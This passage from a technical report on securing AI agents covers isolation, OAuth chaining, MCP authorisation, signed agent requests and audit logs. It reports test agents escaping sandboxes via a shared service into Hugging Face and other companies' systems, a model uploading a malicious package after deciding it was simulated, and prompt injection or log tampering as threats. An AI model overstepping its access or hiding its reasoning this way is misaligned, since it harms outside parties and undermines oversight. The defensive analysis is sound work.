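OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how isolation failed through a service of this kind in July 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests, agents reached the internet through a shared package service, then used exposed third-party credentials to get into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also accessed other companies' environments, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal Labs. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body,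 attributes the escalation to one piece of shared infrastructure with broader access than it needed. The exposed credentials, which OpenAI did not control, were a separate weakness.

OpenAI is now moving workloads that run model-written code into more isolated environments. It has also built network controls meant to stop any single compromised workload or supporting service from opening a route to the internet or to another internal network. In the formula's terms, no single service should be able to enlarge E. OpenAI is also investing in automated tests in which its models continuously simulate attacks on these boundaries.

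Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists similar changes. The company's computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default, and internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. Anthropic has also retired some shared internal services and reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) presents the network restrictions alongside both companies' responses to the summer's incidents, but Anthropic writes that most of this work came earlier.

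The incidents Anthropic reported on 30 July happened in an outside evaluator's environment, where somebody had left internet access open by mistake, so Anthropic's own network rules would not have prevented them. Anthropic has therefore asked organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to use environments without internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model, the API keys should be kept outside the environment, and the tester should verify this configuration before each evaluation.

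A pump manufacturer could copy the default block and the identity checks fairly easily, but retiring shared services would be harder because its staff use them too.

### Identity chaining

The proxy also needs a token that the supplier's service will accept. The manufacturer's authorisation server cannot issue one, because the supplier's service is in a different trust domain and accepts tokens only from the supplier's own authorisation server.

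The buyer usually logs in at the supplier's site and approves the agent's access there. But according to *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), the employer's identity provider, the system through which staff sign in, then has no record of the connection. If 200 employees each connect an agent to ten services, the company has 2,000 connections and no central list of them.

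For access across trust domains, Kasselman and colleagues recommend OAuth identity chaining. The agent first exchanges its current token for a signed grant addressed to the outside authorisation server, then presents the grant to that server to get an access token for the outside service. The original token stays inside the organisation, and the outside company still issues the access tokens for its own service.

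The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant is a version of this for companies that already use single sign-on, which lets employees sign in to several outside services with one company account. Suppose the manufacturer's buyers sign in to the supplier's ordering site this way. The supplier already relies on the manufacturer's identity provider for logins, and the grant extends that reliance to API access.

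1. The buyer signs in to the agent's application through the manufacturer's identity provider. The application receives an ID token, a signed statement of who signed in.
2. The application sends the ID token to the identity provider and requests a grant for the supplier's authorisation server. The identity provider checks whether company policy allows this application to use that service for this buyer.
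3. The application presents the grant to the supplier's authorisation server. The server validates it, finds the buyer's local account, applies the supplier's own policy and issues an access token.
4. The application uses the access token to call the stock service.

The grant in step 2 might contain these claims:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.pumps.example",
  "sub": "buyer-217@pumps.example",
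  "aud": "https://auth.valves.example",
  "client_id": "pumps-purchasing-agent",
  "resource": "https://api.valves.example",
  "scope": "stock.read",
  "jti": "9f31c7d2",
  "iat": 1796119500,
  "exp": 1796119800
}
```

The issuer, `iss`, is the manufacturer's identity provider. The audience, `aud`, is the supplier's authorisation server, so the stock service should reject the grant. The `client_id` identifies the agent's application at the supplier's authorisation server, and it may differ from the name the manufacturer uses. The `jti` claim uniquely identifies the grant. This grant is valid for five minutes.

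The manufacturer's identity provider can refuse to issue the grant, and the supplier can reject it or allow less access than requested. The AAA framework of 2000 divided the authorisation decision in much the same way.

The grant identifies the buyer more precisely than it identifies the agent. It has to name the client application, but if the manufacturer runs 50 agents through one application, all 50 share a `client_id`. An optional `act` claim can identify the agent acting for the buyer, but Parecki and colleagues leave it to later extensions to define how an identity provider should validate an agent's own token and when it should add the claim. Until those extensions exist, a supplier that wants to treat two agents differently needs a separate client registration for each, or a private agreement with the manufacturer.

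The method also depends on single sign-on between the two companies, which a small valve supplier may not have. General identity chaining does not require an ID token, but the supplier must still set up its server to trust grants from the manufacturer's server.

### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Many outside services now offer their functions to agents through tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification's 28 July revision, sets out the current access rules. If the third supplier offered its stock check this way, the purchasing agent would gain access as follows.

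1. The agent's program calls the tool server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply points to a document that describes how the server is protected. The reply should also list the scopes that the call needs.
2. From that document, the program learns which authorisation server issues tokens for the tool server.
3. The program identifies itself to the authorisation server, for example with a web address where the server can fetch the program's details.
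4. The program obtains an access token through the usual OAuth approval in a browser. Its requests must include a `resource` value that names the tool server.
5. The program sends the token with every call.

The tool server must reject any token that does not name it as the intended recipient. If an attacker takes over the supplier's tool server and copies the agent's token, the manufacturer's contract store will therefore refuse it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that this protection works only if the authorisation server supports tokens tied to one recipient. The agent's program must send the `resource` value either way, but some authorisation servers may ignore it.

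A tool server must also never pass on the token it receives. If the supplier's tool server gets its stock figures from a warehouse company, it has to obtain a separate token from the warehouse's authorisation server. If it forwarded the agent's token instead, the warehouse's log could attribute the request to the wrong party, and the warehouse's limits on the supplier might not apply. When several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one of them can use the token to reach the others. Kasselman and colleagues call forwarding an antipattern and suggest token exchange or identity chaining instead.

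The ban covers only credentials. The supplier's tool server is not allowed to forward the token, but nothing in the protocol prevents it from forwarding other data, such as whatever the agent wrote in the `notes` field.

An agent's permissions can grow during a task because, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, tasks can run for a long time and need more privileges as new information becomes available. When a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server should refuse it and list the scopes required. The program then requests a new token with those scopes and the ones it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access it may still need. After several hours of work, an agent may therefore have every permission it needed at any point. Starting a new session for each task would limit this build-up.

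All of this is optional in MCP, so a tool server that accepts calls from anyone still complies. The rules also don't cover tool servers that run on the agent's machine and communicate directly with the agent. These servers take their credentials from the machine's environment, where an agent that can run commands may find them.

### Company-wide approval

Approving each service in a browser becomes tedious when every employee has to do it for a dozen tool servers. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) announced a stable extension in June that replaces these approvals with the identity assertion grant. An administrator approves a tool server once, and the identity provider then issues grants to employees according to their groups and roles. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, and the first tool servers to do so included those of Asana,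 Atlassian, Canva and Figma. The extension relies on an IETF specification that was still a draft in May, so details may change.

On the receiving side, Atlassian says its central authorisation server validates each incoming grant and issues Atlassian's own access token. Its products therefore never have to trust a token from another company, and Atlassian can check grants in one place instead of in each product.

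The extension also closes a gap in the allow-list. With ordinary approval, an employee could connect a work agent to a personal account at a permitted service, and the proxy would detect only the permitted hostname. Under the extension, the company's identity provider determines the account instead of the employee.

Posta, Pathan and Kobler, in *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth*, argue that companies should have administrators manage access to outside applications instead of asking each user to consent. Pathan works for Okta, which sells such a system, but the argument has merit because few buyers can judge whether a supplier's tool server is safe.

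An administrator who approves a service centrally doesn't know which tasks people will use it for. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* explains that a connector is ready the first time an employee opens Claude. An agent may therefore start a task connected to services that the task doesn't need, and data could leak through any of them. Central approval should limit which services an agent can use at all, and the agent's program should enable only the tools that each task requires.

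### The Salesloft Drift theft

An outside service can also hold a company's tokens, and the company then depends on the service to protect them. Salesloft, a sales software company, owns Drift, an AI chatbot that businesses put on their websites. Drift connects to a business's other systems to keep track of customer conversations. Many businesses had approved a connection to Salesforce, where they kept customer records, so Drift held OAuth tokens for their Salesforce data.

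Attackers had access to a Salesloft account on the code-hosting site GitHub from March to June 2025, The Record reports. They later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for its customers' integrations, according to a Salesloft statement quoted by CyberScoop. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the attackers used these tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data. They then searched the data for passwords and access keys that might open further systems.

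Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention that the tokens had been stolen (Krebs on Security, 2025). A Google analyst told CyberScoop that the company knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them (The Hacker News, 2025). Some of the 700 may have lost nothing, and the count of 22 excludes any affected companies that had not disclosed the breach.

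The attackers presented valid tokens for a connection that each customer had approved, so they did not need a flaw in Salesforce or a prompt injection. An egress proxy at a customer's office would not have detected the transfer, because the data went from Salesforce to the attackers without crossing the customer's network. In practice, the customer's boundary had widened to include Drift's cloud environment and a GitHub account at Salesloft, neither of which the customer could inspect.

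Tokens tied to a cryptographic key would have helped if the attackers had copied the tokens but not the key. The identity assertion grant could also reduce the number of long-lived tokens that a service like Drift has to store, because the service can request a new access token when it needs one. But the draft lets an identity provider accept a refresh token, a longer-lived credential, in place of a recent sign-in, so a service that stores refresh tokens for hundreds of customers would still be an attractive target.

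Narrow permissions limit the loss when someone steals tokens. Larsen and colleagues also found that the attackers used tokens for Drift's email integration to access a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only accounts that had been set up to work with Drift, not others at the same companies. The Salesforce tokens allowed much more. In one query, the attackers requested up to 10,000 customer support cases, far more than a website chatbot needs to answer a visitor.

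## Admitting outside parties' agents

When a supplier's agent logs in to upload a quote, the manufacturer it is quoting to decides what the agent can reach but relies on the supplier to identify it. Universities have a similar problem with visitors. In 2002 the European research community set out to let students and staff use the network at any participating institution with the accounts from their home institutions.

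### How eduroam admits visitors

The roaming service eduroam had more than 10,000 locations by 2015, according to *The eduroam Architecture for Network Roaming* (Wierenga, Winter and Wolniewicz, 2015). It passes logins between institutions through a hierarchy of RADIUS servers, as in the paper's example of Paul, from the Dutch organisation SURFnet, visiting the University of Tennessee.

1. Paul's laptop gives the campus access point the name `anonymous@surfnet.nl`, and the access point passes it to the university's RADIUS server.
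2. The university's server does not handle `surfnet.nl`, so it forwards the request to the server for `.edu`. From there the request travels through a root server and the server for `.nl` to SURFnet.
3. The laptop confirms that it has reached SURFnet, then sends Paul's real username and password through an encrypted tunnel. The servers in between cannot read them.
4. SURFnet checks the password and returns an acceptance or rejection along the same route.
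5. The university opens the connection or refuses it.

In eduroam, the home institution authenticates the visitor, and the host decides what access to give. GÉANT, which connects Europe's research networks, says in *eduroam in a nutshell* that the host may place visitors on a separate guest network.

The host never learns Paul's name, which makes abuse harder to handle. If the host blocks his laptop's hardware address, he can change it. The host may then have to block everyone from SURFnet, or ask SURFnet to act. To avoid this, SURFnet can send a Chargeable-User-Identity, a pseudonym that lets the host block Paul alone. The pseudonym stays the same for Paul at one host but differs between hosts, so that hosts cannot combine their records.

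Wierenga and colleagues knew of no serious incident in eduroam's ten years of operation, but they concede that it may have lacked the tools to detect one.

The roles carry over to the supplier's agent fairly directly:

| eduroam | Supplier's quote |
|---|---|
| Visitor | Third supplier's agent |
| Home institution | Third supplier, which identifies the agent |
| Host | Manufacturer, which decides what the agent may do |
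| Guest network | Partner gateway, separate from the intranet |
| Chargeable-User-Identity | Stable pseudonym for each of the supplier's agents |

The supplier can vouch for its agent through identity chaining, and this time the manufacturer's authorisation server accepts the grant. A pseudonym for the agent lets the manufacturer block it if it is faulty, without blocking the supplier's other agents.

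The comparison weakens after the login. Paul gets an internet connection, and the university does not act on what he sends over it. The manufacturer may place an order based on the supplier's quote, so it also needs to know whether the supplier will honour the price.

### Signed web requests

The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is developing a way for automated software to sign its web requests. Its main draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), builds on the HTTP Message Signatures standard. The supplier's agent might upload its quote with these headers, where dots stand for the long encoded values:

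```http
POST /quotes HTTP/1.1
Host: gateway.pumps.example
Content-Type: application/json
Content-Digest: sha-256=:...:
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agents.valves.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
  "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig");
  created=1796119500;expires=1796119560;
  keyid="...";nonce="...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:...:
```

The manufacturer's gateway fetches the public keys from a standard location at `agents.valves.example`, selects the one that matches `keyid` and checks the signature. It can store the keys for later requests.

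The protection depends on which parts of the request the signature covers. The minimum signature in the draft covers the destination host but not the path or the body. Anyone who copied such a signature could attach it to a different quote until it expired, and the recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. The signature in the example also covers the method, the path and a hash of the body, and it expires after a minute. The gateway should require the same coverage and expiry, and should reject a repeated `nonce`, a value meant for one use.

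A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Anybody could register a domain that resembles the supplier's. The manufacturer can remove much of this uncertainty by writing the signing address into its supply contract.

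In September 2026 the draft was still a working-group document, not a standard, and adoption is at an early stage. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Since then Google has begun signing some requests from its agents. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises websites to keep checking IP addresses as well, because many requests remain unsigned. Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* describes a service that checks signatures for websites and lets each site allow, delay or block the sender.

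On the open web, an agent's operator may prefer not to identify it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* gives the example of BrowserUse, which markets its agent's ability to get past anti-bot systems. Websites can give operators a reason to sign. Shopify announced in May 2026 that signed agents qualify for higher rate limits, according to CHEQ, a bot-detection company. More simply, the manufacturer can require signatures from any agent that uses its gateway.

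### Agent cards

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google launched in April 2025, lets agents from different developers exchange messages and tasks. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes it to callers. According to the reference site specification.website, the card must include the agent's name, description, skills and network addresses. Login methods and signatures are optional.

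The card describes the agent that receives a call. If the manufacturer runs an agent that takes quotes, the supplier's agent reads the manufacturer's card to find out where to connect and how to log in. The manufacturer needs the supplier's card only when it calls the supplier's agent, perhaps to ask about a delivery date. The supplier's card therefore does not authenticate the supplier's agent when that agent uploads a quote.

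To sign a card, the publisher puts its contents into a standard order and format, then signs the result. According to the documentation of AG2, a framework for building agents, someone who alters an unsigned card can redirect calls to another host, remove a login requirement or advertise capabilities that the agent lacks. The signature can still be verified after the card has passed through a registry or a cache.

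An attacker could also write a false card and sign it with their own key, so a valid signature is not enough. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* recommends that the operator decide in advance which signers to accept and what to do when someone revokes a key. Even with a trusted signature, the listed skills are still only the publisher's claims. The description is free text, so a malicious publisher could put a prompt injection in it.

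A2A version 1.0 introduced signed agent cards in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and signing remains optional. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports production use in several industries. The number of supporting organisations is a weak indicator of how often agents from different companies interact. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, six of the 30 agents supported A2A, all of them enterprise platforms.

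A separate draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), proposes a card that would list a requesting agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate. This is closer to what the manufacturer needs to know about an outside agent, but the agent's operator writes the card.

### Signed mandates

Neither a signed request nor a card shows that anyone at the supplier approved the price. Payment protocols can record approval. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a user authorises a purchase with a signed mandate. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity company ChainIT, explains that a hash ties the mandate to the transaction's contents and that the protocol returns receipts.

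AP2 covers the buyer's side, so it could show that the manufacturer had authorised its own agent to pay. A quote needs proof that the supplier authorised its agent to make the offer, which the supplier could provide by a similar method. Suppose its sales manager approves an offer of 400 valves at £4.25 each. The supplier's software signs a hash of the part number, quantity, price, delivery date and expiry date with the manager's key, and the gateway recomputes the hash from the quote it receives to check the signature. A standing mandate would save the manager's time, but one that allowed the agent to quote any price above £3.90 would reveal the supplier's lowest price to the manufacturer.

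A mandate for the exact quote proves that someone with the manager's key signed those terms and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the manager read the quote before approving it or was entitled to offer the price. A copied mandate would still pass verification, so the gateway has to record which ones it has already accepted. Blackburn and colleagues cite work by Lan and others that adds single-use enforcement to AP2.

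*Your agents are leaving the building* (Grannis, 2026), written by Google Cloud staff, lists AP2 among the protocols behind commerce between companies' agents but gives no figures for its use. OpenAI and Stripe have a related protocol for checkout by agents, and Visa has one that authenticates agents to merchants. All three centre on a customer's purchase, so two companies that want signed quotes would have to agree on a format themselves.

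### The partner gateway

However well the supplier's agent identifies itself, the manufacturer can limit the damage by offering it very little. A gateway outside the intranet holds copies of the open requests for quotes and has no connection to the contract store or the price list. It offers three operations:

| Operation | The supplier's agent sends | It receives |
|---|---|---|
| Read a request for quotes | Request number | Specification, quantity and deadline |
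| Submit a quote | Fixed fields | Signed receipt |
| Check a quote | Quote number | Pending, accepted or declined |

A quote has no field for general remarks:

```json
{
  "request": "RFQ-2291",
  "part": "BV-50",
  "quantity": 400,
  "unit_price": { "currency": "GBP", "value": "4.25" },
  "max_temperature_c": 60,
  "delivery_date": "2027-01-12",
  "valid_until": "2026-12-15"
}
```

The gateway rejects unknown fields and implausible values. The temperature field replaces a sentence warning that the seals do not suit hot water. If a supplier needs to explain something that no field covers, its staff can write to the buyer.

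The two companies have to agree on what each field means. In the discussion that Grannis published, Google Cloud's John Abel warns that "things break fast" when partners' agents define the same terms differently. If one company includes delivery in the unit price and the other does not, both agents can work correctly and still produce the wrong order.

The gateway can also vary access by supplier. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a website that varies access by the agent's trust level. A user asks an authorisation server to create a session key for an agent, and the server releases the key to that agent once. To log in, the agent combines the key with a random number from the website and returns the resulting code. In the example settings, a high-trust agent has to log in again after two hours, and a low-trust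 agent after five minutes. The trust level also determines which data the agent may see.

In that design, users delegate access to their own agents. The manufacturer would have to set the levels itself, since every supplier has a reason to rate its own agents highly. Kim and Kim also register the agents and the website with the same authorisation server, so two companies would have to agree to share one.

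Quotas should apply to each supplier as a whole. If the gateway counted requests by agent or signing address, a supplier could get a larger allowance by creating more agents or addresses. The number of revised quotes needs a limit too. Otherwise the supplier's agent could start high and lower its price a penny at a time, checking after each revision whether the manufacturer had accepted. If it were limited to three revisions, it would learn much less about what the manufacturer is willing to pay.

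Eduroam is a poor model for logging because its proxy servers stop accounting records from reaching the home institution, so each side has only its own record of a visit. That is acceptable for free Wi-Fi, but companies disputing a quote need evidence that both accept. The manufacturer can sign the gateway's receipt, which can contain the quote number, the time and a hash of the quote. If the supplier later claims that it offered £4.52, either company can check the stored quote against the hash.

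### Authenticated but still untrusted

A valid signature lets the manufacturer know which supplier to contact after an incident but, like the portal login, does not make the supplier's text safe to follow. Even an honest supplier may run a compromised agent. A customer's email could contain a prompt injection that the agent copies into its next message, and that message would still carry the supplier's valid signature.

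The gateway's fixed fields mostly close this route, but it reopens if the companies let their agents negotiate in ordinary language over A2A. In that case, the manufacturer's negotiating agent should have no access to the price list and could instead receive a single target price from the buyer. An injection could still extract that target, but not the other suppliers' prices.

### Authority, liability and unknown suppliers

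A supplier may let sales staff offer a 5% discount and require a director's approval for anything larger. A manufacturer buying from it cannot see these limits, whether it deals with a person or an agent. With people, it relies on job titles, past dealings and occasional phone calls. For agents, the contract could make quotes of up to £2,000 binding if they are signed with the agreed key, and require a named person to confirm larger ones.

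Without such a clause, liability is uncertain. If the supplier's agent mistakenly quotes £4.25 instead of £42.50, the logs can prove what it sent but not whether the supplier must honour the quote. Eduroam offers little guidance on this. GÉANT cites an EU rule that protects network operators from liability for what their users transmit, provided they do not initiate the transmission, choose its recipient or alter its content. This protection is unlikely to apply to a manufacturer that acts on a quote, because the manufacturer is doing more than carrying traffic. Abel advises treating agents like any other contracted service, with agreed terms on risk and service levels.

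A supplier with no contract is even harder to admit. Web Bot Auth requires no earlier relationship, but on a first visit the signature only lets the manufacturer recognise the same party next time. Institutions in eduroam avoid this problem by accepting a common policy before they join. Akamai promotes "Know Your Agent" checks, modelled on banks' checks on business customers. The manufacturer could let unknown agents read its public requests and submit quotes, which an agent can produce in seconds. Before anyone places an order, staff could check the supplier's registration and bank details, which may take days.

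### The Authority Protocol

ChainIT's Authority Protocol is a proposal for proving authority inside another organisation. Blackburn and colleagues designed it mainly for payments but also intend it for other consequential actions.

Each organisation keeps a versioned record of who may act for it, for what purpose, within what limits and with whose approval. In one example, a company called Acme lets its finance director, Jane, approve payments of up to $100,000, with a second approver required above $25,000. Jane authorises a procurement agent to pay approved cloud-service vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month, but not to pass this authority on. The record of Jane's grant is permanent, but the system checks at each payment that the grant is still in force.

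When the agent wants to pay a $3,800 invoice, the protocol works as follows.

1. Software writes out the payment in a fixed format and computes a digest:

   digest = Hash(payer | source | payee | destination | amount | currency | … | expiration)

2. A rules engine checks the agent's identity, its authority and the evidence about the vendor, such as a sanctions screening.
3. A ledger reserves $3,800 of the agent's monthly limit.
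4. The system issues a credential for this one payment. It lasts seconds to minutes and works only with the agent's session key.
5. An adapter at the payment provider recomputes the digest from the actual payment instruction. If the digests match and every other check passes, it uses up the credential and submits the payment.

The checks can use a stored copy of the authority's status, provided that the copy is recent enough:

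current time − time of the status copy ≤ min(limit for the risk level, limit in the policy)

High-risk payments, for instance to a new payee, require a live check.

The reservation in step 3 prevents two requests from spending the same money. If two $4,000 proposals arrive when $5,000 of the monthly limit remains, each would pass a simple comparison with the balance. The ledger handles them one at a time, so only one succeeds. The digest protects against someone fraudulently changing the vendor's bank account after approval. The new account produces a new digest, so the earlier approvals no longer apply.

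The agent can also propose a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, but Jane and a second approver must approve the same digest. Their approval covers only that payment and does not change the agent's limits.

For the valve quote, the supplier would keep the authority record and the manufacturer's gateway would check the result. The protocol gives the other party a decision and the proof it needs, so the supplier would not have to disclose its discount limits, which would be an advantage over a standing mandate.

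The design depends on the supplier keeping its record accurate and on both companies trusting ChainIT's signing keys and status service. For payments, a bank or processor must also build the adapter, because existing payment networks do not generally accept ChainIT's credentials. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol does not stop a compromised agent that can still use its key, or an approver who has been deceived. A prompt injection could therefore lead Acme's agent to pay an approved vendor $4,900 for something Acme never ordered, if the evidence about the vendor was valid.

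The white paper gives this worked example but no test results, so the delay and the rate of wrongly refused payments are unknown. ChainIT also sells the platform that the protocol runs on. A manufacturer with three regular suppliers could get much of the benefit from a contract clause and an agreed signing key, which are far simpler. The protocol would be more useful to a company that buys from hundreds of suppliers it barely knows, but many of those suppliers would be small firms with little reason to maintain a formal authority record.

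## Accounting: audit records and metering

An agreed signing key lets the manufacturer prove what a supplier quoted, but the manufacturer also needs to know what its own agents did. Suppose it discovers that its price list has leaked and that its agents have overspent a purchasing budget. It needs evidence of each agent's actions to investigate the leak. Preventing the overspending would have required a running total of the agents' spending, checked before each order so that an order over budget could be stopped.

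RADIUS uses one record for both auditing and metering, because a dial-up provider could use the same counts of seconds and bytes to bill customers and to show that it had delivered the service. Agents need a separate design for each, because an investigator needs detail and can usually wait for it, while a budget check needs only a few numbers, but before the next purchase.

### What an audit record contains

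Kasselman and colleagues require organisations to keep enough information to reconstruct what an agent did and on what authority. Their minimum audit event has little in common with the accounting record that Rigney specified for RADIUS:

| Question | RADIUS accounting record | Minimum audit event for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | User name (optional) | Authenticated agent identifier |
| For whom? | No separate field | Delegated user or system, if there is one |
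| On what? | Access server, usually with a port | Resource or tool |
| What happened? | Type of service | Action requested and the decision on it |
| When, and as part of what? | Session identifier and duration | Timestamp and correlation identifier |
| How risky did it look? | No field | Risk state that influenced the decision |
| Why did access end or change? | One of 18 reasons for ending the session | Remediation or revocation, and its cause |
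| How much did it use? | Seconds, bytes and packets | No field |

RADIUS accounting begins when service starts, so a refused login leaves no accounting record. The agent event includes the decision, so it also covers refused requests, such as repeated ones for steel contracts during a valve task.

Because the audit records have no quantity field, a read of the contract store looks the same whether the agent received one price or 4,000 contracts. The manufacturer should log the number of records each read returns and the amount of each order.

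A larger gap is that none of the required fields records what the model read before it acted. Tracing an injected instruction requires the program that runs the tools to also log a reference to each document in the model's input.

In RADIUS, the records for a user's simultaneous connections can share a multi-session identifier and carry a running count of the connections. Once the number of Stop records matches the highest count, the accounting server has received them all. An agent's program could similarly number the calls in each task and put the total in the final record, so that an auditor would notice any missing records.

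### Three records from one task

In the price leak, the purchasing agent asked the contract reader for current prices, the contract reader fetched the price list, and the purchasing agent then emailed the third supplier. With complete logging, the three hops would leave these records:

```json
[
  {
    "time": "10:02:11", "task": "valves-2291", "call": 1,
    "agent": "purchasing-agent", "subject": "buyer-217",
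    "resource": "contract-reader", "action": "find_prices",
    "decision": "allow", "risk": "normal"
  },
  {
    "time": "10:02:12", "task": "valves-2291", "call": 2, "parent": 1,
    "agent": "contract-reader", "subject": "buyer-217",
    "resource": "contract-store", "action": "read price-list",
    "decision": "allow", "risk": "normal"
  },
  {
    "time": "10:07:40", "task": "valves-2291", "call": 3,
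    "agent": "purchasing-agent", "subject": "buyer-217",
    "resource": "mail-server", "action": "send to S-310",
    "decision": "allow", "risk": "normal"
  }
]
```

The `task` value is the correlation identifier. The `parent` value, which is not one of the minimum fields, shows that the contract reader fetched the list because of call 1. There is no remediation event because nobody withdrew any access.

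An investigator who starts from the email can search for `valves-2291` and find that the price list entered the same task five minutes earlier. Now suppose the contract store logs only the user's name, as many older systems do:

```json
{ "time": "10:02:12", "user": "buyer-217", "action": "read price-list" }
```

The investigator can no longer tell whether the buyer or an agent opened the list, and until someone finds out, the buyer is the obvious suspect. If the buyer had four agents running that morning, the time alone will not identify the right one, and clocks on different machines may disagree by a second or more. The manufacturer also can't tell whether to suspend the contract reader, the purchasing agent or the buyer's account.

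The contract store could have avoided most of this, because the `act` claim in the token it received identifies the agents. The correlation identifier is harder to preserve, since every program has to pass it on unchanged. If the contract reader generates a new one, the identifier no longer links the earlier records to the later ones, even though each log is correct by itself.

Kasselman and colleagues advise services to log only a token's identifier or hash, because anyone who reads the log can use a full token until it expires.

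### Tamper evidence

RADIUS protects accounting messages in transit with a code based on a secret the two machines share. The code doesn't stop someone with access to the database from editing a record later. Kasselman and colleagues require audit records to be tamper-evident but don't specify a method.

A common method is a hash chain. It uses a hash function H, such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a short value. In practice, nobody can find a second text with the same value. If rᵢ is the i-th record and ‖ means joining two pieces of data,

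hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

The chain begins with a fixed value h₀. For the three records above, the log stores

```text
h1 = H(h0 || r1)
h2 = H(h1 || r2)
h3 = H(h2 || r3)
```

If an administrator changes the agent's name in r₂, an auditor who recalculates the chain gets a different h₂, and therefore a different h₃. Deleting r₂, inserting a record before it or swapping it with r₁ would also change h₃.

The auditor needs a trustworthy copy of h₃ for this comparison. An administrator who can rewrite the whole log can change r₂ and recalculate every later hash, producing a new chain with no internal errors. The manufacturer should therefore regularly send the latest hash to somewhere its log administrators cannot alter, such as an outside timestamping service. This copy is called an anchor.

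Without an outside anchor, deleting records from the end of the chain also goes undetected. If the administrator removes r₃ and h₃, the record of the email disappears, and the first two records still form a valid chain. Even with anchors, the newest records are unprotected until the next anchor. A group of agents that writes 20 records a second and anchors its log every hour has up to 72,000 unprotected records at any moment. Anchoring more often adds little overhead, because each anchor contains only one hash.

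A hash chain can't detect a false entry by the program that writes the log. If that program records a £1,800 order as £180, the chain will protect the wrong amount from later changes. It also can't detect an action that the program never recorded.

The best defence is a second record from a different system. A purchasing system, for example, has its own copy of each order, so comparing the two records would reveal a wrong amount. The agent should not write the only log. If it can run commands on the machine that stores the log, injected text could lead it to stop logging or add false entries. A gateway in front of the tools can write the records on a machine that the agent cannot reach.

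### Whether to keep prompts and reasoning

An organisation can keep the full transcript as well as audit events: the model's instructions, every document it read, its tool calls and any reasoning it wrote before them. For the price leak, the transcript would include the supplier's injected instruction word for word.

The transcript would also include a second copy of the price list, the buyer's messages and the names and email addresses of the suppliers' staff. The contract store limits who can read the price list, but anyone with access to the transcripts could read the copy. Over thousands of tasks, the transcript store would accumulate much of the company's confidential information, making it more attractive to thieves than most of the systems whose activity it records.

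A model's reasoning can reveal information, such as a mistaken belief, that a log of its actions would omit. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public site for Python software. Early in its reasoning, the model wrote that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the system dates showed 2026.

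But reasoning text is weaker evidence of why a model acted. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in the model's own conduct). By the end of August, it attributed them to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. Even with the complete reasoning text for these runs, Anthropic still hadn't established whether the models knowingly disregarded signs that their surroundings were real.

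Training can also make reasoning less informative. Anthropic found that some of its training runs had accidentally used the model's reasoning as training material. It tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. Customers often see less of the reasoning than the developer does, since some providers return only a summary.

To test its explanations, Anthropic is rerunning the models with specific changes to their environment and examining their internal state. The manufacturer could do a simple version of the reruns by running the purchasing agent 50 times with the supplier's quote as received and 50 times with the suspicious sentence removed. If the agent tried to send the prices in 30 of the first 50 runs and none of the second 50, the sentence almost certainly caused the leak, whatever the model wrote about its motives. The reruns would need simulated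 tools so that no real email went out.

Such a test requires the original inputs and the same model version, but not the original reasoning. If the manufacturer can keep only part of the transcript, the inputs are therefore more valuable. The reasoning is still useful because it may suggest which sentence to remove.

The manufacturer can keep the full text in a separate store with few readers and an automatic deletion date, and put only a hash of each document in the long-term audit log. An investigator can then use the hash to check that a surviving copy of the quote is the one the agent read. The hash chain can still be verified after the full text is deleted. A short value such as a price needs a random number added before hashing, because an outsider could otherwise hash every plausible price until one matched.

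### Logs that went unread

How long to keep transcripts depends on how long an incident can go unnoticed. Anthropic's reviews in 2026 suggest that it can take months to notice one, even at a company that specialises in AI and keeps detailed records.

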